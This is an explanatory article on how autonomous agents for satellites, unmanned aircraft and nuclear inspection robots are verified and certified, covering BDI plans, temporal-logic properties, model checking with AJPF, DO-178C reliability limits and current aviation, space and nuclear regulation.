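# Assurance of autonomous agents in spacecraft, aircraft and nuclear waste handling

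## Autonomous agents in spacecraft, aircraft and nuclear plants

An autonomous agent is software that pursues goals people have given it by choosing its own actions, without a person approving each one. Researchers have built and tested such agents for satellites flying in formation, unmanned aircraft and robots that inspect rooms holding radioactive material. Assurance means showing, with evidence, that this software deserves its users' trust. Engineers want agents that can handle situations nobody scripted individually, but the freedom to choose actions also makes the agents' behaviour hard to predict. A wrong choice can cause the loss of a spacecraft, a collision in the air or the spread of contamination.

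### Why these settings want autonomy

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) give four reasons for handing decisions to software: the place is too remote for direct human control, it is too dangerous for people to be near, the work is too long or repetitive for people to do well, or events move too fast for a person to react. They add that autonomy may be cheaper, since human operators need training, monitoring and safe surroundings.

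Ground operators have trouble controlling spacecraft because of distance and, even near Earth, intermittent contact. A satellite in low Earth orbit circles the planet in about 90 minutes and is visible from a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes of each overhead pass (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*). If a fuel line ruptures just after the satellite drops out of view, an operator with a single station must wait more than an hour to respond. More stations or relay satellites would shorten the gap but require more infrastructure. The industry has also begun to replace large single satellites with teams of smaller ones, which must coordinate with each other.

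Speed matters more for aircraft. Dennis and colleagues count collision avoidance by unmanned aircraft among the tasks that are too fast or complex for a human controller. In nuclear work, the reason for autonomy is danger to people. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical job, in which a small four-wheeled robot makes regular rounds of a space containing radioactive material and takes high-quality photographs for later analysis. The robot spares a worker the radiation dose, but the radiation also makes it hard for anyone to go in and fix the problem if the robot gets stuck or knocks something over.

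All of these uses are safety-critical. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) applies that term to actions whose failure could cause loss of life, significant damage to property or damage to the environment. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved, and reports that the nuclear industry makes limited use of AI because developers struggle to demonstrate its safety for specific operations.

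### Automation and autonomy

An automatic system carries out a procedure that people set beforehand. For example, an autopilot that holds a heading keeps correcting the aircraft's course but does not choose where the aircraft should go. Fisher and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision and control. A robot steered by joystick is not autonomous under this definition, however sophisticated its motors.

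Autonomy is a matter of degree. A robot may plan its own path across a room while a remote operator chooses the destination. Fisher and colleagues therefore grade systems on a scale adapted from the one used for road vehicles, based largely on what the human still has to do. Under partial autonomy, the operator must watch throughout and be ready to step in at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator can look away during specified tasks but must respond when the system asks for help. A highly autonomous system needs no attention within stated circumstances, such as a particular area, and a fully autonomous one never needs intervention.

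They distinguish this level of autonomy from its scope, meaning how much the system gets to decide. For example, they compare a vacuum cleaner that steers around furniture with one that also schedules its own cleaning. Designers often narrow the scope to raise the level, because a machine with a narrow job can do it entirely alone, while a broader job includes tasks that still need a person. A satellite that may switch fuel lines without asking, but may do nothing else without permission, would have a high level of autonomy and a very small scope, which would make it easier to assure.

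### The vocabulary of assurance

Abeywickrama and colleagues define assurance as justified confidence that a component, system or service has the properties it needs. In spacecraft, aircraft and nuclear plants, the main one is safety. Developers usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

Certification is the narrower finding by an independent body that a system complies with the regulations for its intended use. Fisher and colleagues stress that this is a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Good evidence about a system is therefore not enough to permit its operation.

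Much of the evidence comes from verification, which checks a system against its specification, and validation, which checks that the system does what its users need in its real setting. Suppose a specification requires a satellite to change fuel lines whenever the pressure in a thruster falls below a set threshold. An engineer who shows that the software always does so has verified it. Validation is still needed to check whether the threshold is sensible and whether changing lines restores thrust on a real satellite.

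Testing, the familiar way to verify software, covers only a sample of what a system might do. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) hold that testing and simulation alone cannot show that an autonomous robot is correct or provide enough evidence to certify it. They argue for adding formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for stating what software must do and proving that it does so. How much engineers can prove about a system depends heavily on how they build it.

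### Two layers: controllers and an agent

Satellites and aircraft stay steady mainly through feedback controllers, programs that repeatedly measure the current state, compare it with the desired one and issue a correction. Control engineers have well-tried mathematics for these feedback loops. But the design of a controller that holds a satellite in its orbit assumes that errors will be small and easy to correct, which is no longer true when a thruster breaks. Something then has to choose a different controller or different hardware.

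In the usual design, feedback controllers in a lower layer handle continuous motion, and a separate agent in an upper layer makes the decisions that a pilot or operator would otherwise make. Fisher, Dennis and Webster give the example of an unmanned aircraft. Once the destination is fixed, the autopilot can fly there by itself, and the agent intervenes only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

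A controller works with numbers, such as a fuel pressure of 65.3, while an agent works with discrete statements, such as "this thruster is broken". In the satellite systems that Dennis and colleagues built, an abstraction engine between these two layers turns sensor readings into statements for the agent, and the agent's decisions into commands for valves and switches.

The older alternative models the whole system as one hybrid automaton, a diagram of states in which each state has its own equations for how physical quantities change. In a heating system, for example, the temperature rises according to one equation in the state "heater on" and falls according to another in "heater off". Each state also has a condition, such as "below 21 degrees", and the system must switch to the other state when that condition no longer holds. The formalism is precise, and because it describes the controller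 and the physical world together, proofs about it apply to actual temperatures.

Dennis and colleagues object that such an automaton works badly when decisions are complicated. The decision logic becomes tangled with the control equations, which makes the automaton hard to read and hard to reuse on another vehicle. It is also difficult to extract a high-level account of why the system acted as it did, which an investigator would want after an accident or a near miss.

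Their last objection is that hybrid automata are hard to verify. To check a hybrid automaton, a tool calculates the range of values that the physical quantities can reach in each state. That range depends on the values at entry, which depend on the previous state, so engineers can rarely check one part in isolation and must often redo the whole analysis after a change. Some widely used tools also accept only simple linear conditions, so a decision that a programmer would write as one logical test becomes a series of artificial states. Finally, the tools normally check a model of the system, whereas a certifier would prefer results about the program that will run.

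In *Reducing Code Complexity in Hybrid Autonomous Control Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues compared the size of two versions of a satellite controller. One used an agent, and the other was a conventional finite state machine, which is a diagram of states without the continuous equations. Each spare thruster added seven lines to the agent version to translate that thruster's readings into a common format, while the plans that made the decisions did not change. The state machine grew "exponentially", according to that paper, although another version, *Reducing Code Complexity in Hybrid Control Systems* (2010), says only that it grew "more than linearly". The comparison stops at five thrusters and measures the agent version in lines of code but the state machine in states and table entries. It supports the claim that the agent version grows more slowly, but it is too small to establish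 by how much.

Splitting the system into two layers makes it hard to convert back into a hybrid automaton, so engineers cannot directly use tools that analyse software and physics together. A proof about the agent covers only its decisions, so engineers need separate evidence about the physical results of those decisions.

### Beliefs, desires, intentions and plans

The upper layer could be a neural network, which can also act without supervision, but its reasons would be opaque. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise, because methods based on explicit symbols and rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned methods typically scale better. Work on verifiable agents has mostly favoured explicit rules, particularly the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *BDI Agent Architectures A Survey* traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account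 of human intention. A BDI agent's beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently acting on.

GWENDOLEN, a programming language that Dennis and Farwer introduced, expresses an agent as a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body:

    trigger : guard ← body

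The trigger is an event, usually the arrival of a new belief or goal. The guard is a condition on what the agent currently believes, and sometimes on its goals. The body lists the steps to carry out. With its names simplified, the satellite's plan for a thruster that fails while drawing on its first fuel line looks like this:

    +broken(X) : { B using_line(X, 1) } ← perform(change_fuel_line(X))

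The plus sign means that the agent has just acquired a belief, B means "the agent believes", and X is a variable that the program replaces with the name of a thruster. Under this plan, when the agent comes to believe that a thruster is broken, and believes that the thruster is using fuel line 1, it requests a change of fuel line. If the thruster is already on line 2, the agent follows another plan and switches to a spare thruster instead.

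Suppose thruster x is using line 1 and the fuel pressure at its output collapses. The abstraction engine compares the reading with a threshold, which the programmers set at 1, and passes the agent the percept broken(x). A percept is sensor information expressed as a statement. The agent then runs one reasoning cycle.

1. It adds broken(x) to its beliefs, and this addition counts as an event.
2. It processes any messages from other agents. Here there are none.
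3. It looks for plans whose trigger matches the event and tests their guards. Since using_line(x, 1) is among its beliefs, the plan above applies, with x in place of X, and the body becomes an intention.
4. It executes the step in the body, which sends a request to the abstraction engine.

The abstraction engine then sets the valves, records that the thruster is on line 2 and deletes the belief that the thruster is broken. If the pressure stays low, the next batch of sensor data will restore that belief, and this time the plan for line 2 will apply. Nobody had to draw a separate branch for line 1 failing and then line 2, or specify what happens for each order in which two thrusters could fail.

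"Belief" here is a programming metaphor, not a claim about minds. A belief is just an entry in a data store, and "the agent believes p" means that p is in the store or follows from what is there. The satellite code, for example, deletes the entry "broken" once it has issued the valve commands, before any new reading has confirmed that the repair worked. Fisher and colleagues observe that one could say a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at a fixed temperature, but that its behaviour is too simple for this description to be useful.

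The vocabulary is useful when the reason for an action matters. Fisher and colleagues compare a car that speeds because it has a false belief about the speed limit with one that speeds because it has calculated that speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. The two cars may move identically, but an engineer would look for the first car's fault in its information and the second car's fault, if it has one, in its plans.

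### Always and eventually

Proving something about an agent first requires stating it exactly, including when it has to hold. Temporal logic has two operators for expressing this timing. □ ("always") means at every future moment, and ◇ ("eventually") means at some future moment.

A lift in an office building needs both. Its doors must never open between floors:

    □ ¬ doors_open_between_floors

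where ¬ means "not". And whenever someone presses the call button, the lift must come at some point:

    □ (button_pressed → ◇ lift_arrives)

where → means "if ... then". Engineers call the requirement about the doors a safety property, because it rules out something bad, and the requirement about the call button a liveness property, because it promises something good. A lift bolted to the ground floor with its doors shut would satisfy the safety property perfectly, which is why a specification normally needs some of each.

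A proof that a satellite will eventually change its fuel line sets no deadline for the change, so it doesn't limit how far the satellite may drift in the meantime. A designer who needs to limit the drift must state a time limit separately.

Watching the lift for a day cannot prove that its doors will never open between floors, since they might do so tomorrow. It also cannot prove that a call will go unanswered, since the lift might still be on its way. Checking such properties requires a method that covers every possible run of the program. For GWENDOLEN agents, this is a model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which tests formulas built from these operators and the agent's beliefs.

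## What regulators require before autonomous software may be used

A proof about an agent helps bring it into service only if the responsible authority accepts proof as evidence. Aviation authorities publish detailed rules and check each aircraft design against them. Space agencies mostly set the rules for their own missions. The UK's nuclear regulator sets broad goals, and site operators must argue that they meet them.

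### Aviation: severity and probability

The certification of a large airliner starts with engineers listing the failure conditions of each system, such as a total loss of braking or a false altitude on the pilots' displays, and grading them by the severity of their effects. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) use nearly the same scale. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be, and the more checks developers must make on any software that could cause it.

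| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | about 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
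| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | no limit | E | 0 |

The limit for catastrophic failure conditions, one in a billion per flight hour, comes from accident records. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures of the aircraft's systems. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the combined probability of all such failures to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, which leaves 10⁻⁹ for each. They also require that no single failure, however unlikely, cause a catastrophe.

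Engineers can use service records to calculate very low failure rates for hardware. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software faults are design errors rather than the result of wear. They are in every copy from the first day and cause a failure whenever certain circumstances arise, so a second computer running the same program will fail at the same moment as the first.

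For this reason the authorities ask developers to show that they worked carefully enough to keep serious errors out of the software, rather than to give a probability that it will fail. Developers usually do this by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues as ED-12C. Both authorities accept DO-178C as one way to comply, but it is not law, and a developer who prefers another way has to persuade them that it is as good.

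The last two columns of the table come from DO-178C. Its objectives concern the development process and the evidence that process produces. Developers must show, for example, that the requirements are accurate and consistent, that the code meets them, and that every piece of code traces to a requirement. At Level A, someone other than the author must check 30 of the 71 objectives.

Level A also requires tests to show, for every decision in the program, that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "change the fuel line if the thruster is broken and is using line 1", one test makes both conditions true, a second makes only the first false, and a third makes only the second false. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests. When *n* is large, this is far fewer than the 2ⁿ possible combinations, so most combinations may go untested even at Level A.

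DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, but it explicitly attaches no failure rate to its levels. Meeting every objective therefore does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours. The case for treating the objectives as adequate for such software rests on engineering judgement and on the good record of airliner software so far.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

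Measuring the failure rate directly would be more convincing, but it would take too long. Suppose that a program fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

    e^(−λT)

A tester who has seen no failures wants to claim, with confidence C, that the rate is no higher than λ. The test must therefore be long enough that a program with rate λ would have had at most a 1 − C chance of getting through it. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 1 − C and solving for T gives

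    T = −ln(1 − C) / λ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, the program has to run without a failure for −ln(0.05)/λ, or about 3 billion hours (342,000 years). A thousand copies running side by side would need 342 years. If the program fails once, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program and should strictly restart the test.

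Testing can verify the less demanding limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition. This takes 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred test rigs could complete in about four months. The limit for a hazardous condition takes 30 million hours, which is impractical for most projects.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, described this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and considered ways around it. One was to measure how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. But collecting enough failures to support an extrapolation down to 10⁻⁹ also takes far too long. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and take a vote among the outputs. If the versions failed independently, their small failure probabilities would multiply into a tiny one, as with the two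 pumps. However, experiments had shown that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Demonstrating that a particular set of versions fails independently would take about as many hours of testing as before.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached the same limit by a different calculation. If an assessor starts out knowing almost nothing about a program and then watches it run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is only about one half. They also considered other evidence, including good development practice, experience with similar products and formal proof. Each gives some reason for confidence, but they found no rigorous way to combine this evidence into a claim anywhere near 10⁻⁹.

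Certifiers must decide whether to approve software before it carries passengers, so they cannot wait for evidence from service. The world's airliners together fly tens of millions of hours a year, so even if they all ran one unchanging program, they would need decades to accumulate three billion hours.

Both calculations also assume that the tests present situations in the same proportions as they will arise in service. That assumption is reasonable for a braking computer but weak for an agent meant to handle situations nobody scripted. A simulator can save many hours by running faster than real time, but it includes only the rare events its developers thought of, at the frequencies they guessed. For an aircraft's most dangerous functions, the arithmetic alone supports the doubts of Luckcuck and colleagues about relying on tests.

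### Proof as certification evidence

RTCA published DO-178C with a supplement, DO-333, which lets developers use formal methods to meet objectives they would otherwise meet by reviewing or testing the software. Airbus had already replaced tests of individual program units with mathematical proofs for some of the A380's flight software.

Developers who use formal methods under DO-333 must write the property and the model in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning. The method must be sound, so it may fail to prove a true property but must never report a property as proved when it can be false. Developers must also justify every assumption behind the analysis and still run some tests on the actual flight computer, because a proof about a program cannot show that the hardware executes it correctly. If they rely on a tool's results without checking them separately, they must qualify the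 tool by giving separate evidence that it works.

In principle, a developer seeking certification could offer a model checker's result as evidence that an agent's code meets a requirement such as "if a thruster breaks while using line 1, the agent requests a change of fuel line". The certifier would want to know why the developer trusts the model checker, why the set of inputs it explored is realistic, and whether the program on the aircraft is the one it analysed. A successful proof would cover every run under those assumptions, including rare ones that no test would reach. It would not give a probability, because the remaining doubt is about the assumptions, and nobody has a failure rate for those.

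### Spaceflight: agencies that regulate themselves

No outside authority certifies the flight software of a science satellite. In the United States an operator needs a licence for a commercial launch, and the FAA protects people on the ground by limiting expected public casualties to one per 10,000 launches. Once an uncrewed spacecraft is in orbit, a bad decision by its software mostly endangers its owner's mission, and the owner decides how much of that risk to accept.

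NASA sorts its uncrewed missions into four classes by how much risk it will accept, from very little in Class A to much more in Class D, which covers low-cost or experimental missions. It classifies software separately, with software for crewed spacecraft in the highest class. Its engineering rules, NPR 7150.2, and its software assurance standard, NASA-STD-8739.8, require more checks when the consequences of failure are more serious. For any component that could cause or fail to prevent a serious hazard, NASA project managers must achieve the condition-by-condition test coverage that DO-178C requires only for Level A. On major missions, a separate team with its own budget and managers repeats part of the verification.

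European space projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), a partnership of space agencies and industry. ECSS standards bind a company only when a customer such as the European Space Agency writes them into a contract, and the customer can drop or change individual requirements to suit the mission. Engineers assign software to categories A to D according to the consequences of its failure, much as in aviation. Each project sets its own reliability targets, so no single figure such as one in a billion applies to all missions.

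Unlike the aviation rules, the ECSS standards describe degrees of autonomy. At level E1, ground controllers run the mission and the spacecraft handles only urgent safety problems by itself. At E2 it carries out a schedule they send, at E3 it adapts its operations to events, and at E4 it works towards goals and makes new plans on board. An agent that switches fuel lines when a thruster breaks is at E3, and one that also rearranged the mission afterwards would be at E4. The scale helps a customer specify how much a spacecraft should do alone, but it includes no method for the supplier to show that a spacecraft at E4 will make good decisions.

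This arrangement makes an autonomous agent easier to try in space than in the other two fields. A mission director can put one on a class D satellite, learn from its mistakes and use the record to argue for a larger mission. Airliners have no equivalent, since the rules apply in full from the first commercial flight.

### Nuclear: the operator makes the argument

In the UK a company needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) to run a nuclear site. Each licence carries the same 36 conditions, which are binding but broad. One requires the licensee to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, but does not prescribe what a safety case for a robot must contain. Health and safety law also requires the licensee to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". This means it must take any available precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved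 is grossly disproportionate to the risk removed.

ONR's inspectors judge these arguments using the regulator's *Safety Assessment Principles*, which are guidance for inspectors, not rules for licensees. For a computer that performs a safety function, inspectors look for evidence from the supplier that it followed good practice at every stage. They also look for an examination of the finished product by people independent of the supplier, who might analyse its code or run many randomly chosen tests.

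Such tests can be informative here because nuclear engineers often measure a protection system's reliability per demand, not per hour. A system that shuts a process down may have to act only once in several years. If it is allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, then by the formula above it must handle about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure. Testing on that scale is a large effort, but it is feasible because the system has a single, well-defined job, and only for that reason.

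The goal-setting approach suits new technology in that no rule presupposes a human operator or a particular development process. A licensee may therefore offer a formal proof about an agent, and ONR will consider it on its merits. But the licensee has no list of objectives by which to judge when it has done enough. It has to build its argument before it learns whether the regulator finds it convincing, which gives it a reason to prefer familiar equipment.

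ONR staff helped to narrow this uncertainty in 2021 by writing a white paper on autonomous systems in hazardous places, *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, with researchers including Luckcuck, Fisher and Dennis, who have published widely on verifying agents. The paper advises developers to define the robot's tasks clearly, trace requirements through the design into the deployed system, and extend the usual hazard assessment to risks that arise from autonomy. It also recommends making the autonomous parts as transparent and verifiable as possible, and checking the system by several methods whose results can confirm or contradict each other, with most effort on the parts that matter most for safety.

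The white paper is advisory, and following it does not guarantee a licence. Developers can follow its advice on transparency far more easily if they keep decisions in a separate agent with readable plans than if they train a single network to do everything.

### Where autonomous software strains the rules

Aviation rules assume a pilot. Several grades of the severity scale refer to the crew. A failure is major if it gives them much more work, and hazardous if it leaves them too overloaded to perform their tasks reliably. Those definitions lose much of their meaning when software does the crew's work. Pilots also qualify to fly through training, medical checks, examinations and hours in the air, without a complete written specification of good judgement. When an agent takes over some of the pilot's decisions, its developers have to write that specification, because DO-178C gives them no other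 starting point.

European law on unmanned aircraft sorts operations by risk. Low-risk flights in the "open" category need no prior authorisation, but they must have a remote pilot who can intervene. In the "specific" category, the operator assesses the risks of the planned operation and applies to the national authority for authorisation. Only the riskiest operations, in the "certified" category, need the kind of approval that airliners do. An autonomous aircraft may therefore get permission to inspect a remote pipeline long before one could carry passengers.

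The rules also assume that people write down fixed requirements and then write code to meet them. In slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their joint draft standard for machine learning, SAE International and EUROCAE list three features of engineering on which current certification depends. Engineers start from explicit knowledge such as requirements and models, humans design the software so that other humans can understand it, and the source code can be traced to functional requirements. A component trained on data lacks all three, because its behaviour comes from examples, its inner workings are hard to interpret, and no requirement corresponds to any particular number inside it. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, an earlier analysis from the same joint effort, set out to explain why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used" for such systems.

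BDI agents fit the old assumptions much better, because people write the plans and an engineer can trace a plan for a broken thruster to a requirement about broken thrusters. But the agent selects plans at run time according to its beliefs, so its behaviour in an unusual situation may depend on several plans that different engineers wrote for different requirements. Tracing each plan to its requirement does not show that the combination is safe. A developer also needs requirements for the agent's behaviour as a whole, and a way to check them over every sequence of events.

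### The rules for AI in late 2026

Neither EASA nor the FAA has finished a set of rules specifically for AI, though EASA is further along in drafting them. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels. Level 0 AI gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions, and Level 1 AI assists people. Level 2 AI makes decisions or acts under human oversight. Level 3 AI, or "advanced automation", may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. Most agents in this field would belong at Levels 2 and 3.

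On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, its first proposal for AI rules, prompted by the EU's AI Act. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but it requires the European Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and human oversight, when it writes aviation rules. EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications on the trustworthiness of AI, meant to maintain the current level of safety. The proposal also includes guidance on how to comply.

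AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, but EASA's list shows that comments stayed open until 10 March 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported that EASA had yet to publish its responses six months later. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it leaves out Level 3. It is also general, and a further proposal is to adapt it to particular areas of aviation. This is a large task, because the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, including those on airworthiness, air operations and unmanned aircraft. The proposal is not binding until the authorities complete this work.

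The AI Act is binding law, but the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has already amended it, along with the EU's basic aviation regulation. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026, and the final text appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July.

Level 3 appears so far only in guidance. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper on AI, which extends the earlier guidance to advanced automation, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and took comments until 12 August (EASA 2026). The agency counts "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches as AI, including expert systems and symbolic reasoning (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). A BDI agent, which selects hand-written plans by checking conditions against its beliefs, would plausibly fall under that heading. Its developers could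 then face AI requirements on top of DO-178C, even though the agent learns nothing from data.

EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the industry's ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The first issue will cover only machine-learning components that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze before use. Developers must assess the hazards, and they may not use the standard if the assessment puts a component above Level C, meaning that its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

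SAE International and EUROCAE explain the limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The practical limits of testing also support it. An image classifier will make some mistakes, so its developers have to measure how often, and a large test campaign can still demonstrate the rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour that corresponds to Level C.

ED-324 is still a draft. The committee's first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments by April 2025, when the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The page of EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026, with a study of reinforcement learning to follow by mid-2027. Once published, the standard will be voluntary unless an authority recognises it, as EASA and the FAA have recognised DO-178C. A developer of an autonomous aircraft could then use DO-178C and DO-333 for an agent with written plans, and ED-324 for the camera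 system that detects what is ahead for the agent.

The FAA has published a plan, the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), but not a proposed rule. In it, the FAA favours introducing AI in small steps, starting with low-risk uses and building on existing aviation processes and industry standards. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, because an assessment made before approval can remain valid only for a system that stays the same. It also warns against treating AI as a person, since responsibility for safety has to rest with the people and companies that build and use it. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to bring their approval processes for new technology closer together and to speed up the introduction of automated flight decks (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

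Nuclear regulators have issued statements and run trials without changing the law. ONR and the Environment Agency held a "regulatory sandbox", in which they discussed possible uses of AI, including the control of robots, with the industry before anyone had applied for permission. They reported on it in 2023. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a strategic plan the same year with its own scale of autonomy, from AI that offers insights to AI that operates a plant without people.

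In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be together with how much autonomy the system has, and to design the surrounding plant to stay safe if the AI fails. The paper creates no new duty. A British licensee that wants to send an autonomous robot into a contaminated room must still make its case under the same 36 licence conditions that apply to its pumps and cranes.

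## Checking every decision an agent can make

Dennis and colleagues obtain a proof about an agent, which a developer could offer a regulator, by running the agent's own program in a model checker. The checker tries every combination of inputs on a stated list and tests whether a property holds on each run.

In a later keynote paper, also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis illustrates the idea with a robot that has two plans. It stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and follows a path if it believes there is one. The property to check is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so there are four cases to check. If the programmer has mistakenly given the path plan priority, the robot drives at the obstacle when the sensors report both. Testing the plans one at a time would not reveal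 this error. Dennis says it is typical of the errors the method finds, in which programmers have not correctly specified what happens when several events coincide.

### From a list of inputs to every run

The method has five steps.

1. Engineers list everything the agent can learn from outside. This information arrives only as percepts from the abstraction engine or messages from other agents, so they read the abstraction engine's code for every belief it can add, and the other agents' code for every message they can send.
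2. They replace the sensors, motors and surroundings with a small Java program, the environment model, which sends the agent a random selection from the list.
3. AJPF explores every outcome of those random choices and checks the property on each run.
4. Engineers add stated assumptions about the world, such as "the sensors are correct", and deduce further properties from them by ordinary logic.
5. If there are several agents, engineers check each one separately and combine the results, again by logic.

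Engineers have to run AJPF again if the agent's program changes, but if they only learn more about the sensors or motors, they can keep the AJPF result and redo the deduction.

AJPF can explore every outcome because GWENDOLEN programs run in an interpreter written in Java. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, which executes Java programs and can save a program's state and return to it later. When the environment model makes a random choice, AJPF follows one outcome to its end, then goes back and follows the others. If a run breaks the property, AJPF reports it as a counterexample, which the programmer can use to trace what went wrong.

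Some runs never end. But if the program has a finite number of states, an endless run must eventually return to a state it has already visited, which AJPF need not explore again. To check that something eventually happens, AJPF searches for a loop that the program could repeat forever without the event occurring.

The random environment is cruder than the real one. Its inputs can indicate that a driver is braking and accelerating at once, or that a person has vanished between two readings. This makes a successful proof stronger, because a property that holds for all these inputs also holds for those that can really occur. A counterexample is less conclusive because it may depend on an impossible combination, although Dennis and colleagues note that a faulty sensor could send contradictory information.

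"Every run" means every run that the environment model allows. People compile the list of inputs by hand and may miss one. In their satellite work, the team also treated reasoning as instantaneous and let percepts change only when the agent acted, so the check did not cover new information that arrives while the agent is deciding. It also did not cover corrupted messages or messages from unknown agents.

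### A language for stating properties

AJPF's property language adds operators for the contents of an agent to the temporal logic that the lift example used.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| B (belief) | The statement is among the agent's beliefs or follows from them |
| G (goal) | The agent has the statement as a goal |
| I (intention) | The agent has the goal and has selected a plan to achieve it |
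| A (action) | This was the last action to change the environment, and this agent took it |
| P (percept) | The statement is a percept that is true in the environment |
| U (until) | One condition holds until another becomes true, which must happen at some point |
| R (release) | One condition holds up to and including the moment another becomes true, or for ever if that never happens |

Formulas can also use "not" and "or", from which "and" and "if ... then" follow. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens. A subscript shows which agent the formula is about. For example, this formula requires a car's cruise control to accelerate only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front:

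    □ (A_car accelerate → B_car safe)

The language is deliberately simple. It has no clock, so it cannot express deadlines. It has no way to refer to "every square" of a grid, so an engineer must write out a condition for each one. Finally, B can apply only to a single basic statement. Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose a general principle in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, that an agent should never intend anything it believes will eventually lead to something bad:

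    B (p → ◇ bad) → ¬ I p

AJPF cannot check this formula because the belief it contains is an "if ... then" statement about the future, so engineers have to break the principle down into specific rules like the one for the car.

### Beliefs in place of facts

The usual safety property for a critical system is □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. Proving it for a robot would require a model of the motors, the floor and any people nearby. Dennis and colleagues instead prove

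    □ B ¬bad

which concerns only what the agent believes. In the same way, they replace ◇good, "something good eventually happens", with ◇B good, "the agent eventually believes that something good has happened". AJPF can check these properties because they depend on a finite set of beliefs and plans, whereas the physical consequences of an action have no such limit.

A proof of □B¬bad shows that the agent always believes that nothing bad has happened, but not that this belief is true. If the contact sensor on an inspection robot fails, the robot may knock over a drum of waste and still believe that it hasn't.

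Dennis and colleagues explain □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that description fits □¬B bad better. An agent with no means of detecting danger would never believe that it was in danger, so it would satisfy □¬B bad without necessarily satisfying □B¬bad. The rule for the car avoids this weakness by requiring the agent to believe "safe" before it may act.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster give two reasons for checking an agent's choices against its beliefs rather than against what actually happens. The first is that no model of the real world is exact, so nobody can prove what an action will do. The second is that people judge each other this way. We consider a person's behaviour safe if they took account of the information they had and competently chose the safest option. Safety analyses of aircraft usually just assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft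 safe, but engineers can examine an agent's choices directly.

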